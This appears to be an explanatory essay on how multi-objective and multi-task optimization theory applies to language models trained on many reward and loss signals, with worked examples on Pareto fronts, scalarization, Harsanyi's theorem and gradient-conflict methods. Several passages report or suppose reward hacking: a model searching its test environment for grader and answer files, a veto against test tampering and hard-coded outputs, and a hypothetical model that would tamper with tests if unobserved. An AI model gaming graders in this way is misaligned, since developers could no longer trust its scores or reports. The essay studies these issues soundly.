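# What multi-objective and multi-task optimization theory says about AI models trained on many signals

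## Many training signals and one network

Multi-objective optimization is the mathematics of choosing one option when more than one measure of success counts. The strongest design for a bridge is rarely the cheapest, so an engineer who cares about both has to trade some strength for a lower cost. Multi-task learning is a related field within machine learning that trains one model on several tasks together instead of a separate model for each. Both fields predate today's language models but are relevant to them, because a current language model is a single network trained with many signals. Its developers score it on predicting text, pleasing human raters, passing software tests and refusing dangerous requests. The theory can explain a good deal about what scores such a mixture can produce, but what it implies about the resulting model's goals, if the model has any, is much less settled.

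### How a signal changes a network

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or word fragment. A very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, determines how the network computes these probabilities. The network is a policy in the sense that it gives each possible output a probability for each input.

Training changes the weights. In the simplest case it does so through a loss, a number that measures how badly the network did. If the next word in a document is "Paris" and the network gave that word a probability of 0.5, the usual loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Had the network given it 0.9, the loss would be about 0.11. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, so the training program moves every weight a little the opposite way. In symbols,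 with θ for the weights, L for the loss and η for a small step size, one gradient step is

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ).

Pretraining, the first and longest stage, consists of a great many such steps.

When the training signal is a reward, there is no correct text to copy. The model writes an answer, a grader scores it, and the training step makes high-scoring answers more probable. This is called reinforcement learning. In one widely used version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the program compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the step makes the two right answers more probable and the six wrong ones less probable. If all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the group provides no training signal.

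A training signal is any loss or reward that developers use to change the weights. Developers also measure many things that are not signals in this sense.

### The signals behind one 2026 model

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an unusually full list of the signals used to train a model. Beam is a large open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its weights. It has 501.3 billion parameters but uses only 23.4 billion for any one token, because a small component called a router picks which parts of the network process that token. The table lists Beam's main training signals.

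| Signal | What earns a good score | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | Giving high probability to the next token, over 23.8 trillion tokens of web text, code and science | Loss |
| Router terms | Spreading work evenly across the network's parts, and keeping the router's numbers moderate | Two small losses added to the first |
| Demonstrations | Reproducing selected example answers | Loss |
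| Checkable tasks | A correct mathematical result, code that passes every test, a right answer from a web search | Reward of 1 or 0 |
| Rubric judges | A report or spreadsheet that meets enough of a weighted list of criteria | Reward of 1 or 0 |
| Length cost | Using fewer tokens | Deduction that grows with length |
| Cheating veto | No sign of tampering with tests or hard-coding the expected output | Correctness score drops to 0 if a judge objects |
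| Preference model | Beating a fixed reference answer, according to a judge model calibrated on human ratings | Five levels between 0 and 1 |
| Knowledge calibration | Answering correctly, or admitting ignorance | 1 if right, 0.5 for abstaining, 0 if wrong |
| Safety judge | Refusing or redirecting harmful requests, and answering harmless ones | Pass or fail |

Reflection's cheating veto was a training signal, and its judge read only the submitted code. The company also monitored the model's written reasoning for signs that it intended to cheat, but deliberately applied no training pressure to that reasoning, so the monitoring was only a measurement.

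Reflection trained one copy of the model on the coding, mathematics and search rewards and another on helpfulness and safety, then merged them by training a third copy to match their token probabilities. The rewards therefore trained two separate copies and shaped the released model only indirectly. Other developers combine signals more directly. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a survey of such methods, the language model Kimi k1.5 learned from checkable rewards, a learned reward model and a length reward with an explicit weight, and QwQ's later training mixed mathematics and coding checkers with general reward models.

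Either way, the signals may not agree. Reflection describes the principles it wanted to teach as "often in tension with one another": safety can conflict with following instructions, and helpfulness can reduce accuracy.

### Two situations that share a name

Researchers call all of this "multi-objective", and the word covers two quite different situations.

In one of them, several rewards score the same answer. When Beam submits a software patch, the tests, the length penalty and the veto all apply to that submission. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (Yuan, Diao and colleagues, 2026) studies the same pairing of correctness with concise reasoning. In the other, separate tasks have separate prompts and share only the network's weights. For example, the same network has to solve algebra problems and console people, and each task is graded on its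 own criteria.

Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, use robots to illustrate the difference between multi-task and multi-objective problems. A kitchen robot that boils a kettle, opens the fridge, cooks and washes up has a multi-task problem, because the jobs are distinct and happen at different times. A humanoid robot that must run fast while meeting targets for stride, energy use and arm position has a multi-objective problem, because all of these objectives apply to every movement. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation*, instead use "multi-objective" for a set of ten separate robotic manipulation tasks. According to *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020), multi-task problems can be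 framed as multi-objective, but the method it presents is meant for a single policy that must trade off objectives.

Conflict between rewards for the same answer and conflict between separate tasks need different remedies. If one reward favours a thorough answer and another favours a short one, adding capacity doesn't remove the conflict, because a single answer can't be both two thousand words and fifty words long. With separate tasks, a network that can tell the prompts apart and has enough capacity for both skills can in principle give each prompt its best answer. These tasks conflict because they share a network, which may have too little capacity, fail to distinguish the prompts, or undergo a weight change that helps one task and harms another.

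The apparent conflict between refusal and helpfulness in safety training, for example, is not the stubborn kind. Reflection's judge passes a refusal if the request was harmful and an answer if it was harmless, so it never requires both for the same request. A model that could always tell harmful requests from harmless ones would pass every time, so the trade-off presumably comes from requests that are hard to classify.

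### Trade-offs, weighted sums and interference

With one reward, any two policies can be ranked by score, though they may tie. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that with several rewards, some objectives will usually conflict and no policy will be best on all of them. The standard replacement for "best" is Pareto optimality. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) calls a setting of the network's weights Pareto optimal if no other setting does better on one task without doing worse on another. The Pareto front is the set of score combinations that Pareto-optimal settings achieve.

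On Reflection's own conversational safety tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Beam would dominate a hypothetical rival that scored 85% and 80%, because it does better on both measures. A rival that scored 93% and 75% would do better on harmful requests but worse on harmless ones, so neither model would dominate, and the theory gives no basis for choosing between them. Reflection places Beam on the Pareto front of the open-weight models it compared. The formal definition is stricter because it considers every setting the network's weights could take, including untried ones.

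The usual way to pick a point is scalarization, which means combining the objectives into one number. Linear scalarization uses a weighted sum. For k losses the training program minimizes

λ₁L₁(θ) + λ₂L₂(θ) + … + λₖLₖ(θ),

where the λs are zero or positive and, by convention, add up to one. Beam's pretraining is a plain case. Reflection adds its load-balancing loss to the text-prediction loss with a coefficient of 0.0005, and its other router loss with a coefficient of 0.00001. (These do not add up to one with the text loss, but rescaling all the weights together leaves the best solution where it was.)

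Shares of the data also act as weights. Safety tasks made up 5% of the reinforcement learning mixture for Beam's helpfulness-and-safety copy, and knowledge calibration about 3%. The 5% share gives safety a nominal weight of one twentieth in the average gradient. So developers can scalarize by choosing a data mixture, without writing down a weighted sum.

Changing the reward weights can reverse which of two answers training favours. If correctness earns one point and 0.1 points are deducted per thousand tokens, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens scores 0.6 and a wrong one of 1,000 tokens scores −0.1. If the deduction rises to 0.4 points, the scores become −0.6 and −0.4, and training pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Yuan and colleagues call this reversal "advantage priority inversion" when it arises in reinforcement learning. *SMOPD* (2026), which proposes training a separate model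 for each reward, criticises the standard methods for fixing one trade-off at training time and requiring one set of parameters to handle every reward at once.

Signals are not always combined as a weighted sum. The cheating veto cancels the correctness score whatever the tests showed. For prompts with many simultaneous instructions, averaging about 22 grading criteria each, Reflection gave a reward of 1 only if the answer met every required criterion. This produced more fully successful answers than averaging the criteria did. Results about linear scalarization do not automatically apply to such rewards.

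Gradient conflict occurs when a small step that improves one objective worsens another. Munn and colleagues detect it by taking the inner product of the two gradients, which is negative when the gradients conflict. Suppose a network has two weights, and one loss has the gradient (1, 0) and the other (−0.5, 1). The inner product is −0.5, so a small descent step using only the first gradient raises the second loss. A small descent step using their sum, (0.5, 1), still lowers both losses. Gradient conflict describes one moment in training, so it does not by itself show that the finished network must do worse on one objective to do better on another.

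A finished model shows negative transfer when it does worse on a task because it also trained on others. Zhang and colleagues measure this for pairs of tasks by comparing the average reward after joint training with the average after training on each task alone. Suppose a model scores 0.8 and 0.6 on two tasks after training on them separately, and 0.9 and 0.4 after training on them together. The average falls from 0.7 to 0.65, so the pair shows negative transfer even though the score on the first task rose.

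Beam showed both harmful and helpful transfer between tasks. Reflection trained it on tasks in which it had to question a simulated customer before acting, then noticed it asking needless follow-up questions in ordinary conversation. The company had to add penalties to suppress the habit. But Beam's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, rose from 50.1 to 57.9 during a stretch of training that included no search tasks.

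### Objective, behaviour and goal

Everything so far concerns scores, but a claim about what a model is trying to do needs to distinguish between training objectives, patterns of behaviour and goals. A training objective is the formula that developers optimize, such as a point for passing the tests minus a penalty for length. A pattern of behaviour is what the network does across many inputs, such as writing code that passes the tests. A goal is an outcome that the model represents internally and chooses actions to bring about.

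Developers write the training objective and can observe a model's behaviour, but they have to infer its goal. Suppose a model reliably submits code that passes its tests. Its goal might be to produce working software. Its goal might instead be to get a passing grade, in which case it would presumably tamper with the tests if it expected to get away with it. Or it might have no goal, only many coding habits that training strengthened because they happened to pass. All three models would earn the same reward for the same honest submissions. *Physics of RL*, an essay built on a mathematical toy model, makes a related distinction between reasoning about how to get reward and behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning.

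Odd behaviour also does not always reveal whether a model is pursuing a goal or following a habit. In a test of DNA-design skills, Reflection found Beam searching its working environment for file names that suggested graders, rubrics or expected answers, though Beam found nothing it could use. A model with the goal of a high score would search like that, but so might a model with a habit of looking for test files before starting work. That habit is sensible for a programmer and easy to acquire from training data full of software tasks.

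The question, then, is what the theory of multi-objective and multi-task optimization implies about the goals of a model trained on many signals. There are four main answers:

1. The signals add up to one weighted objective, and the model comes to act as though it were pursuing that sum.
2. Conflicting signals leave the model with separate habits, each tied to the kind of prompt that trained it, and no overall goal.
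3. Varied signals favour one general strategy that pays under nearly all of them, and the leading candidate is reward-seeking, or choosing actions by what the model believes its grader rewards.
4. The theory implies nothing about goals until someone adds further assumptions about how networks learn and generalize.

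## The view that many signals act as one weighted objective

The simplest of the four answers begins with how a training program works. A run that adds its losses minimizes one number. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so a step on two losses with weights λ₁ and λ₂ is

θ ← θ − η (λ₁∇L₁(θ) + λ₂∇L₂(θ)),

and the program would take exactly the same step on a single loss equal to λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂. Nothing in the update records that there were two.

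Training on a mixture of tasks also optimizes a weighted sum, in which each task's weight is its share of the prompts, regardless of how its grader computes a score. Explicit sums are common too. According to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), most studies of multi-objective alignment reduce several rewards to one. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues against this practice but calls it dominant.

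This is arithmetic, and it holds within any training stage that keeps the weights on its signals fixed. Beam went through several stages, so no single sum covers its whole training history. Supporters of the weighted-objective view go further and expect the finished model to act as though it were pursuing the sum. The best argument for this is geometric.

### Why efficient compromises maximize a weighted sum

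If higher scores are better and every weight is positive, a policy that maximizes the weighted sum of its scores is Pareto optimal. A policy that did better on one objective and no worse on the rest would have a higher sum, so no such policy exists.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) states that when a weight is zero, maximizing the weighted sum guarantees only weak Pareto optimality, meaning that no other policy does better on every objective at once. For example, with all the weight on accuracy and none on brevity, two equally accurate policies tie even if one is more long-winded, and maximizing the sum may select that one.

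Conversely, every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum if the set of achievable expected scores is convex. A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. For two objectives, the proof goes as follows.

1. Plot every achievable pair of expected scores (x, y), call the set S, and pick a Pareto-optimal point P = (p, q).
2. Let Q be the region where both scores are better than at P, so x > p and y > q. No point of S lies in Q, because such a point would dominate P.
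3. S and Q are convex and do not overlap, so a straight line separates them. In other words, there are numbers w₁, w₂ and c, with w₁ and w₂ not both zero, such that w₁x + w₂y is at most c everywhere in S and at least c everywhere in Q.
4. P belongs to S and sits at the corner of Q, so the line passes through P and w₁p + w₂q = c.
5. Neither weight is negative. If w₁ were, then moving far enough to the right inside Q would push w₁x + w₂y below c.

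Therefore, no achievable point has a higher weighted sum than P. The line is called a supporting line because it touches S at P and all of S lies on one side of it. With three objectives, the line becomes a plane.

If policies can randomize, S is convex. Suppose one policy averages (10, 0) and another averages (0, 10). A third policy tosses a fair coin before an episode (one complete attempt at a task, such as writing one answer), then follows the first policy for the whole episode on heads and the second on tails. This policy averages (5, 5). With a coin that lands heads with probability p, it averages (10p, 10(1 − p)), and varying p from 0 to 1 gives every point on the segment between (10, 0) and (0, 10). The same method works for any two achievable points, so S contains the whole segment between them. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) uses this method to prove the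 link between Pareto optimality and weighted sums, explicitly assuming that the machine can store a random number at the outset.

A language model comes close to meeting that assumption. It samples its tokens at random, and each token depends on the ones before it, so the opening words of an answer could select the policy for the rest, as the coin does. But the one network must be capable of both policies, and if its capacity is limited, the set of scores it can achieve may be non-convex.

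A finite Markov decision process is the standard model of sequential choice, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) counts how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, giving later visits less weight. Each objective's score is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by a fixed reward, so the achievable scores form a convex shape with flat sides. Deterministic policies, which never randomize, achieve the scores at its corners. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that with K objectives, mixing at most K such policies is enough to find the best compromise, even if the user's preferences over average costs are nonlinear.

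*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) concludes that if policies may be randomized, a designer needs to compute only those that are optimal for some weighted sum of the objectives, because mixtures of them supply the rest of the Pareto front. The designer needs other policies only when preferences are nonlinear and policies must be deterministic.

### Three policies and two kinds of average

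Suppose two graders score a model's explanations, one for accuracy and one for clarity. Policy A always scores (10, 0), which means its explanations are perfectly accurate but unreadable. Policy B always scores (0, 10), and Policy C always scores (4, 4).

Suppose policy A scores 10 on accuracy and 0 on clarity, B scores 0 on accuracy and 10 on clarity, and C scores 4 on both. With weight w on accuracy and 1 − w on clarity, A earns 10w, B earns 10(1 − w), and C earns 4. The better of A and B always earns at least 5, so no weights select C. Yet C is Pareto optimal among the three, because A is worse on clarity and B is worse on accuracy. One of the main objections to single rewards in *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is that a weighted sum can't find good compromises that lie in a concave region of the Pareto front.

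Randomization seems to answer them only if average scores are what matter. An even mix of A and B averages (5, 5), which beats C on both scores, so once mixing is possible C is no longer Pareto optimal and the weighted sum correctly excludes it. But each reader gets a single explanation that is either unreadable or wrong, and might well prefer C. If the value of an explanation is the lower of its two scores, C is better than the mix.

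| Policy | Expected scores | Lower of the two expected scores | Average of each episode's lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| B | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Even mix of A and B | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The last two columns apply the same utility function, a rule that turns several scores into one number, at different points in the calculation. Here the function is the minimum. Averaging the scores across episodes and then applying the function gives the utility of the expected scores. Applying the function to each episode and then averaging the results gives the expected utility of the scores. The order makes no difference with a weighted sum, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, but it matters with the minimum, because averaging first lets a good score in one episode make up for a bad score in another.

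*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) calls the first criterion scalarised expected returns and the second expected scalarised returns. It recommends choosing between them by whether the user benefits from the average over many runs or from the outcome of a single run. The first suits a commuter who makes the same journey every day and may care about cost and comfort averaged over months. A patient has only one course of treatment and would probably object to a doctor choosing it at random, so the second fits better.

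A third possibility is to apply the function at every step within an episode. Suppose the first step scores (10, 0) and the second (0, 10). The totals are (10, 10), so their minimum is 10, but the minimums of the individual steps add up to 0. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) recommends the stepwise version for cases such as penalizing a combination of objectives that is dangerous at any instant.

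A developer who wants C can set the reward to the lower of the two scores, and expected reward then favours C. This reward is still one objective, but like Beam's all-or-nothing reward for prompts with many instructions, it is not a weighted sum of the original signals. The weighted-objective view therefore needs a small amendment. Developers may combine the signals for a single answer in any way they like, and the training run then adds up the results across prompts and tasks.

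### Harsanyi's theorem

The convexity argument shows that a weighted sum can describe any efficient policy. Harsanyi's theorem, from economics, is stronger because it implies that a rational decision-maker who serves several interests has to use one. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) addresses how a society should weigh its members' interests, but the mathematics applies equally to signals. The version of the theorem in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) has four assumptions.

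- Each individual has preferences over lotteries, meaning outcomes with probabilities attached, that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The individual can compare any two lotteries, never ranks them in a circle, and does not reverse a preference when both options are diluted with the same third lottery. Preferences are also continuous: if one lottery is better than a second and the second better than a third, some mix of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
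- The group's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
- If every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. This is Pareto indifference.
- Everyone uses the same probabilities.

It follows that the group's utility V is a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant:

V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₖVₖ.

By Pareto indifference, V depends only on the individual expected utilities. By the axioms, the utility of a mix of two lotteries is the average of their utilities, weighted by the mixing probabilities, both for each individual and for the group. V must therefore be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. Pitis stresses that the weights are the same in every situation. These assumptions allow negative weights, and ruling them out requires the stronger condition that the group prefers whatever its members unanimously prefer.

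The theorem doesn't apply to either way of using the minimum, because each breaks a different assumption. Taking the lower of the expected scores gives A and B a value of 0 each and an even mix of them a value of 5, but the axioms require a mix of two equally good options to be exactly as good as either one. Averaging each episode's lower score obeys the axioms but breaks Pareto indifference. For example, a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) and a coin toss between (10, 10) and (0, 0) both give each grader an expected score of 5. Both graders are therefore indifferent between the tosses, so Pareto indifference requires the tosses to have equal value, but the average lower score is 0 for the first and 5 for the second.

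When the theorem is applied to a trained model, the signals take the place of the individuals and the model takes the place of the group. If the model's preferences satisfy the axioms, and it is indifferent between two options whenever each signal scores them equally, then it has one fixed set of weights. Both conditions are strong, and gradient descent guarantees neither. Even a learned preference for some turn of phrase that none of the signals scored would violate the second.

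Philosophers also object that the original theorem adds up utility numbers that may not measure well-being, which *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* describes as the standard objection. Training signals raise a similar problem. A score from a preference model and a pass mark from a unit test have no common unit, so their relative weights mean little until someone sets their scales.

### The reward hypothesis

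In reinforcement learning, the claim that one number is enough takes the form of the reward hypothesis. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single received signal, the reward. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), including Sutton, went further and suggested that intelligence and its associated abilities can be explained as a means of maximizing reward. They expected this account to cover multiple objectives easily, and wrote, in a passage Vamplew and colleagues quote, that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives.

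In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out what must be true of a goal for Sutton's claim to hold. They treat a goal as a preference ordering over probability distributions of histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. If the ordering satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, it can be represented by a utility function over histories, and the reward for each step can be defined as the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. But calculating this reward may require remembering the entire history.

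For a Markovian reward, which depends only on the latest experience, they need a fifth axiom. Take two possible futures and put the same event t in front of both. The axiom requires the strength of the preference between them to change by a factor γ(t) that depends on t alone. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some reward function r gives

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

for every event t and history h. This is the familiar discounted sum of rewards, except that the discount may vary from one event to another.

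The result narrows the dispute to particular axioms. Bowling and colleagues discuss a driverless taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. They accept that a list of separate rewards can express goals that a single reward can't, but point out that every such goal breaks at least one axiom. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) questions the first axiom, completeness. A person may find justice and mercy impossible to compare, which is different from finding them equally good. Anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to rule out goals that involve such incomparable values. A deployed model has to output something, so it can't decline to choose, but its forced choices don't necessarily form a consistent ranking.

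The theorem is also about whoever holds the preferences. Bowling and colleagues separately treat the case where a designer holds them and gives rewards to a learning agent. Language models fit this case, and here the theorem shows that a designer with rational preferences can express them as a reward. It implies nothing about what the network comes to prefer after training on that reward.

### Rankings that no single reward reproduces

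Suppose a developer ranks each policy by the lower of its two expected scores, and a policy that tosses a coin to choose between A and B scores 5, which places it above both A and B. Under any single reward, the coin-toss policy's expected reward is the average of A's and B's, so it can't beat both, and no single reward can reproduce the developer's ranking.

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if a single Markovian reward can express a ranking of policies built from several expected rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards can express it too. Apart from degenerate cases, a single Markovian reward therefore cannot express ranking by the worst score, counting how many scores reach a threshold, maximizing one score subject to a minimum on another, or strict priority, where a second score only breaks ties in the first.

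How damaging this is depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate point out that some reward will always make a particular policy the best one, if that policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly because training seldom finds the best one, so the order of the mediocre ones matters too. That seems fair for language models, whose training surely stops well short of the optimum.

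Defenders of a single reward can reply that the excluded rankings are irrational. Bowling and colleagues show this for constraints. Suppose a developer maximizes helpfulness but requires average safety of at least 0. Option X has helpfulness 2 and safety 0, and option Y has helpfulness 5 and safety −1, so the developer prefers X. Each option is then mixed evenly with Z, which has helpfulness 0 and safety 1. The mix with X has helpfulness 1 and safety 0.5, and the mix with Y has helpfulness 2.5 and safety 0. Both mixes meet the safety requirement, so the developer now prefers the one with Y. Mixing both options with the same third option has reversed the preference, which violates the independence axiom. The constraint therefore conflicts with expected utility, not only with the Markov condition.

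A cap on the share of harmful answers is still a sensible constraint, and developers can pursue it by changing the weights on the objectives during training. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* lists several methods that do this, including Lagrangian relaxation, which raises the weight on a constraint while the model violates it. Every update then follows some weighted sum, but the sum keeps changing, so the claim that the run minimizes one number no longer holds as stated.

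Strict priority, which Vamplew and colleagues also raise, is easier to imitate with a weighted sum. Suppose safety scores come in steps of 0.01 and helpfulness ranges from 0 to 1. If safety has 101 times the weight of helpfulness, one step of safety adds 1.01 to the sum, more than any possible gain in helpfulness, so safety comes first. Randomized policies can differ in average safety by arbitrarily small amounts, so no finite weight gets the entire ranking right, but a developer who only wants a very cautious model may not mind.

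Other objections arise because the right action can depend on past rewards. In an example from *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, utility is the lower of two totals, and an agent chooses between adding (4, 4) and adding (0, 5). If it has already collected (3, 3), the first option is better, since the lower total is then 7 instead of 3. If it has collected (5, 0), the second is better, by 5 to 4. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this causes problems for standard algorithms because they rely on the value of an episode being the sum of the values of its parts. The problem is milder for language models because their input normally contains the conversation so far, and a grader can read the whole transcript before giving a score.

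### Unequal patience and unequal beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem combines preferences at a single moment. Pitis shows what can go wrong over time, using an agent that values both work and play. Play is worth 0.5 a day and work 0.3. Each day of delay multiplies the value of play by a discount factor of 0.5 and the value of work by 0.9. Adding the discounted values gives these totals.

| Plan | Total value |
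|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table, so it plays again and ends up with the worst of the four plans. Pitis proves that the problem doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If objectives may have different discount factors, no way of combining them can both satisfy Harsanyi's conditions and ensure that the agent will still want to follow today's plan tomorrow.

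Letting the weights depend on the past fixes this. After each day, the agent multiplies the weight on play by 0.5 and the weight on work by 0.9. On the second day, working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing one more day and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the agent starts working. The agent must store one extra number per objective, but it still has a single overall objective, which now depends on the past. With equal discount factors the problem disappears, and Pitis regards the ordinary weighted sum as justified. That case includes the common arrangement in which every grader scores a finished answer once. It may not include an agent that works for months on behalf of people with different time horizons.

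Critch drops another of Harsanyi's assumptions, that everyone uses the same probabilities. Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake evenly, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice on red and to Bob on green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer the second policy.

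A robot with fixed weights will not carry out that bet, because it maximizes the same combination of Alice's and Bob's utilities whether the cake turns out to be red or green. Critch proves that every fixed-weight rule leaves at least one of them worse off than the bet does. An efficient robot has to shift its weights towards whoever predicted the colour better. If it starts with equal weights and sees red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's.

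Even here, the bet maximizes a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, as each of them calculates these beforehand. Only the weights on what happens after the observation have to change. This complication doesn't arise in most training runs, because the program averages all its rewards over answers that the model actually sampled. The signals therefore share one set of probabilities, even when two judge models disagree about the facts. With shared probabilities, Critch recovers Harsanyi's fixed weights as a special case.

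### One objective in training, several drives in the result

Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology, and this argument bears more directly on what a trained model is like inside. Animals have many drives, including hunger, thirst, pain and attachment, and the relative weights of these drives vary. Food, for example, is worth more to a hungry animal. This variation alone does little to rule out a single objective, because hunger is part of the animal's state and a reward function may depend on the state.

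The threat comes from where the drives came from. On the account that Vamplew and colleagues give, evolution optimized for one thing, reproductive success, and produced organisms that don't necessarily represent reproduction as a goal at all. They want food, company and sex, and reproduction follows. If that is a fair comparison, a single training objective can produce an agent with several drives, none of them aimed at the objective itself. Vamplew and colleagues allow that an artificial agent trained on one reward might likewise develop internal rewards of its own. (They also warn that unrestricted maximization of a single reward is dangerous. That is an argument against building such a system, and doesn't show that training fails to produce one.)

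The convexity argument applies to any Pareto-optimal policy, regardless of what produces its behaviour, so it can't rule out a model made of separate habits with no single objective. For example, a network could have two unconnected habits, one for solving algebra problems and one for consoling people. If each habit got the best achievable score on its task, the network would maximize every weighted sum of the two scores. It would then act as though it had a single objective, even though it contained none.

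The claim that a model acts as though it maximizes a weighted sum is nearly empty if it covers only the prompts the model was trained on. It becomes a real prediction when the same weights are applied to other prompts. If the claim holds, a model that gives up two points of helpfulness for one point of safety in conversation should make the same trade when it writes code or runs a long task unsupervised, including in situations its training never covered.

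## The view that conflicting signals leave separate, context-bound habits

A training step can improve the weighted sum of the task losses and still make the model worse at one of its tasks. People who expect a trained model to hold separate habits reason that if two tasks keep conflicting in this way, pushing the same weights in opposite directions, training will favour a network that treats the two differently. The mathematics of these conflicts is clear, but the inference that they produce separate habits is less rigorous, and the inference from habits to goals is less rigorous still.

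### Two tasks that pull apart

Suppose a network has two weights. Task 1 improves fastest when the weights move in the direction g₁ = (4, 1), and task 2 improves fastest in the direction g₂ = (−1, 1). These directions are the negative loss gradients. A small step d improves a task by roughly the inner product of d and that task's direction. The inner product of g₁ and g₂ is 4 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −3, so a small step in either task's direction harms the other task.

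Ordinary training adds the two directions and moves along (3, 2). Task 1 gains 4 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 14, and task 2 changes by −1 × 3 + 1 × 2 = −1. The total rises by 13, even though task 2 gets worse. Some other steps would have helped both tasks, and several algorithms exist to find them.

One method is PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", which Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*.

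1. Compute the inner product of the two directions. If it is zero or positive, leave both alone.
2. If it is negative, remove from each direction the part that points against the other. For task 1, this means replacing g₁ with g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂, where ‖g₂‖ is the length of g₂.
3. Add the adjusted directions.

In the example, g₁ becomes (4, 1) + 1.5 × (−1, 1) = (2.5, 2.5). This has an inner product of zero with g₂, so following it does not hurt task 2. Similarly, g₂ becomes (−1, 1) + (3/17) × (4, 1), or about (−0.29, 1.18). The two add up to about (2.21, 3.68), which helps both tasks. With more than two tasks, the program repeats the subtraction against each of the other tasks' gradients in random order.

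The multiple-gradient descent algorithm, MGDA, is older. Désidéri published it in 2012, and Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, adapted it to deep networks. It considers every weighted average αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂ and picks the shortest. For two tasks there is a formula,

α = (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²,

with α cut off at 0 and 1. Here the average is (5α − 1, 1), which is shortest at α = 0.2, where it equals (0, 1). Each task gains 1.

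The shortest average, d, is a good direction because every task gains at least ‖d‖² from it, which is positive unless d is zero. If some task's direction had an inner product with d smaller than ‖d‖², mixing a little of that direction into d would produce a shorter average, which is impossible.

CAGrad, from *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021), is a compromise between MGDA and ordinary training. It starts from the average direction g₀, which is (1.5, 1) in the example, considers all steps within a distance c‖g₀‖ of it, and chooses the one that makes the smallest gain of any task as large as possible. When c is 0, CAGrad is ordinary gradient descent, and as c grows it approaches MGDA.

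| Method | Step | Change in task 1 | Change in task 2 | Task 1's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (3, 2) | +14 | −1 | 50% |
| PCGrad | (2.21, 3.68) | +12.5 | +1.47 | 32% |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (0.86, 1.64) | +5.09 | +0.77 | 31% |
| MGDA | (0, 1) | +1 | +1 | 20% |

The steps differ in length, but a developer can offset that by changing the step size, so the balance between the two tasks' gains matters more than the size of the gains. The last column shows that every step is a weighted sum of g₁ and g₂. PCGrad's is about 1.18g₁ + 2.5g₂. Giving task 1 any share of the weight between 15% and 40% would help both tasks here, so a developer who had fixed it at 30% would have taken much the same step without a special algorithm. Unlike a fixed weighting, the algorithms choose new weights at every step.

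### Where the algorithms stop

MGDA stops at a point where the shortest weighted average of the task gradients, using no negative weights, is zero. Such a point is called Pareto stationary. To a first approximation, no direction from it improves every task at once.

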